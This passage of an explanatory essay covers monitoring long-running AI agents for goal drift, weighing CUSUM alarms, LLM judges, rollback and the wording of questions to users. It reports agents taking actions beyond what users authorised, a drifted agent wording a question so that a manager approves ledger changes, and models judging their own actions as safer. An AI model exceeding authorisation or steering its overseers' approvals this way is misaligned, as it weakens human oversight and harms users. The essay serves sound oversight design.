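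A deterministic check takes little more computing than rereading. After an alarm at step 125 of the finance run, ordinary code could confirm that the agent has not written to the ledger and detect that the rule against doing so is missing from its summary. But an agent can pass such a check and still have drifted from its goal, since tracing invoices breaks no rule.

### A second check before the question

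If the cause is still unclear, the software can consult a judge before it interrupts the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a language model reviews risky actions in the user's place. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it blocks go to a second stage, where the same model reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

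| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage therefore clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also dismisses about 11% of the correct ones. Suppose the finance agent's software puts a check with these rates behind a CUSUM with a threshold of 4.7. The CUSUM alone has an average run length of 345 steps and a mean delay of 4.7 steps. With the check, a needless question reaches the manager about once in 7,300 steps. When the check wrongly dismisses an alarm, the CUSUM restarts and soon alarms again, so the mean delay rises only to 5.3 steps. Raising the CUSUM threshold instead, until needless questions were equally rare, would increase the mean delay to about 8 steps.

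This calculation assumes that the check has a fresh chance to be right at every alarm. If it repeats its mistake instead, the manager never hears about one drift in nine. With the earlier figures (5 minutes lost per needless question, 2 minutes lost per drifted step, and one drift in 200 steps), the check saves about 3 minutes of needless questions per drift. But a drift that continues from step 120 to the end of the run wastes about 160 minutes, so the missed drifts add about 17 minutes of wasted work per drift, averaged over all drifts.

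A check that wrongly dismisses one alarm seems likely to dismiss the next, because a second reading of the same messages could easily lead to the same conclusion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed to the action. A safer rule would let the check dismiss one alarm, then send any further alarm in the next 20 steps straight to the manager. Needless questions would then come about every 3,400 steps, and drift that the check had wrongly dismissed would reach her after about nine steps. Auto mode similarly turns to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

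The check's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that giving a model overseer a detailed account of another model's work cut the errors it missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised its false alarms from 39% to 60%. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. Auto mode's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It performed worse on the unauthorised actions when Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the tool results. Without the user's messages, it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

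### Going back and trying again

If the check confirms that something is wrong, the software can return the agent to an earlier step and let it continue from there. Dubey tested this on 55 failed runs that deterministic checks had flagged. The software took each run back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then reran it with one of several messages. Dubey averaged the results over three repeats.

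| Message to the agent | Failures recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 16% | 14.7 |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 6.4 |
| An instruction to check the work again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The full finding, with values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

After Dubey corrected for testing several messages, naming the failed check was the only message that clearly beat resampling. Adding the values did not help further, even though 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, including those that had already succeeded, naming the check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It recovered 25 failed runs and broke no correct ones, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs. A drift detector would sometimes send back runs that were on track, so its net gain would probably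 be smaller.

Most of these failures were wrong totals and skipped tool calls, not goal drift. In a separate test with five runs for each of five kinds of failure, a retry fixed four of the five runs with goal drift and none of the other 20. An agent that has drifted may do the job properly from a clean start, but an agent with a broken tool gets the same bad result.

A rollback should leave the agent with a record of what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about its mistake. But the agent has to call this tool itself, and an agent that has drifted may see no reason to.

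### Rollback or a person

Restoring an agent's context does not undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes demonstrations in which a restored agent made the same payment twice because nothing in its state showed that the first payment had gone through. The software therefore needs a separate record of the agent's effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that very few agent systems can reverse such effects.

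*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that either rolls a drifted agent back or reports the drift to a person. An outside detector supplies the step at which drift probably began. A small language model judges that step and then works backwards until it finds several steps in a row that fit the task. It requires several because a drifted agent may briefly return to the task. For each drifted step, the model lists the writes that succeeded and uses the tools' documentation to decide which are reversible. If the model finds only reads, the system rolls the agent back to before the drift. If it finds any write, even a reversible one, the system sends a person an incident report, because it cannot yet undo writes itself.

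The researchers tested the rollbacks on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, by inserting an instruction for a different task into the agent's history. A GPT-4o agent scored 35.3% without drift and zero with it. Recovery with a trained 2-billion-parameter model raised the score to 27.5%, while the same model without training recovered none of the loss. When the misleading text remained in the environment, for example in a mailbox, the agent also needed a warning to ignore it. With the warning added, GPT-4o scored 35.0%, compared with 42.5% without drift. GPT-4o mini scored 7.5%, compared with 20.0%, because it often failed to use the warning.

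These tests did not cover drift that involved writes, and an inserted instruction is probably easier to recognise than a detour that grows out of the task. The system also depends on a good estimate of when drift began. A CUSUM could supply one, but the search should still start at the alarm, because the published version only moves backwards from the estimated step and would miss any later writes. If the finance alarm sounds at step 155 and the CUSUM dates the drift to step 121, a search from step 121 would find no writes and trigger a rollback, leaving the corrections made since step 150 in the ledger.

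### What the question should contain

When the software asks the user, the wording strongly affects the answer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent then asked to send the auditor a harmlessly named file that it had filled with raw invoice data several steps earlier. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half of the decisions were about forbidden actions.

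| What the display showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original words and a log of events | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each display. The last two displays performed about the same when a violation depended on a chain of several steps.

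A useful question after a drift alarm therefore gives the user's original words, the goal that the agent now seems to have, the action that prompted the pause, and concrete options. In the finance example, it could read:

> You asked for a third-quarter report and said the agent must not write to the ledger. For the last five steps the agent has traced invoices, apparently to make the ledger and the sales database agree. The mismatch does not affect any figure in the report. Should the agent add a footnote about the mismatch and return to the report, or keep tracing without changing the ledger?

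The options matter because they make the manager choose between two goals.

### Keeping the agent's framing out

A drifted agent might instead write, "The regional revenue figures don't match. Shall I finish reconciling them so that the report is accurate?" The message contains nothing false, and the manager may well say yes. Her answer then enters the agent's context as an instruction that seems to authorise changes to the ledger.

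No published experiment has compared questions written by drifted agents with questions written from the original instruction, but there is evidence that both models and people are prone to this mistake. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them rate code and other actions, either in a fresh context or in the conversation where the model had apparently produced them. Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared in that conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

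Telling a model that it had produced the action did not by itself cause the bias, so the same model can probably write the question, as long as it works in a fresh context from the stored instruction and a log of the agent's actions. The log should come from the software, as in Hossain and colleagues' design, not from the agent's own account.

People are poor at catching problems in routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues,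 only six of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that they think harder when asked about the overall approach, although plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. A plan is not enough, because the agent may not follow it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

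Helping people find problems faster may not make them more careful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that helped users find errors in an agent's work faster, but Hossain and colleagues point out that it also gave users false confidence.

### Whether the agent can use the answer

A good answer helps only if the agent changes course. Zou and colleagues measured this in InterruptBench, which tests agents on websites. When a message added a missing detail 60% of the way through a task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44%, and three open-weight models between 23% and 30%. Success rose quickly over about the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off, so an agent that has not adapted by then probably won't.

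The message seldom did harm. Depending on the model, one to five of the 165 tasks succeeded without the added detail but failed with it. More typically, an agent failed by acknowledging the correction but leaving its old work in place. In the map task, for example, one agent left the old starting point in the form and reported travel times from there. The finance agent could similarly agree to stop correcting the ledger but still build the report on figures it had already changed. After a correction, the software should list everything the agent has produced since the estimated onset, to be discarded or rechecked.

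Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models handle late corrections worse. The evidence for this is shaky because their table gives identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four times tested, even on individual websites, which looks like a copying error.

### Restarting the monitor and learning from the answers

Once the user has answered, the monitor resets its CUSUM to zero. If the user has changed the task, the software must also update the text that the judge compares the agent's work with. For example, if the manager decides that she does want the ledger corrected and the text isn't updated, the judge will flag every correction and the alarm will soon sound again.

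If the agent had drifted, the monitor needs to check whether the correction worked. It can repeat the sequential test used at the start of a run, which would usually give a result within the ten or so actions that agents take to adapt. The monitor could then switch to CUSUM.

Each answer also labels the alarm as justified or needless, which helps the developer adjust the threshold. For example, the 52 test cases for auto mode include unauthorised actions that Anthropic's employees had refused. Careless approvals distort these labels, and the wording of the question affects how much. Suppose half of all questions follow real drift, so the true ratio is one needless question for each justified one. If users approved at the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured with the short description, the developer would count about 2.8 needless questions for each justified one. With the display arranged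 around consequences, the developer would count about 1.2 for each justified one.

Even perfect answers would not show how much drift the monitor misses, because they come only from runs in which it raised an alarm. To estimate that, the developer needs someone to review a random sample of the runs with no alarm.
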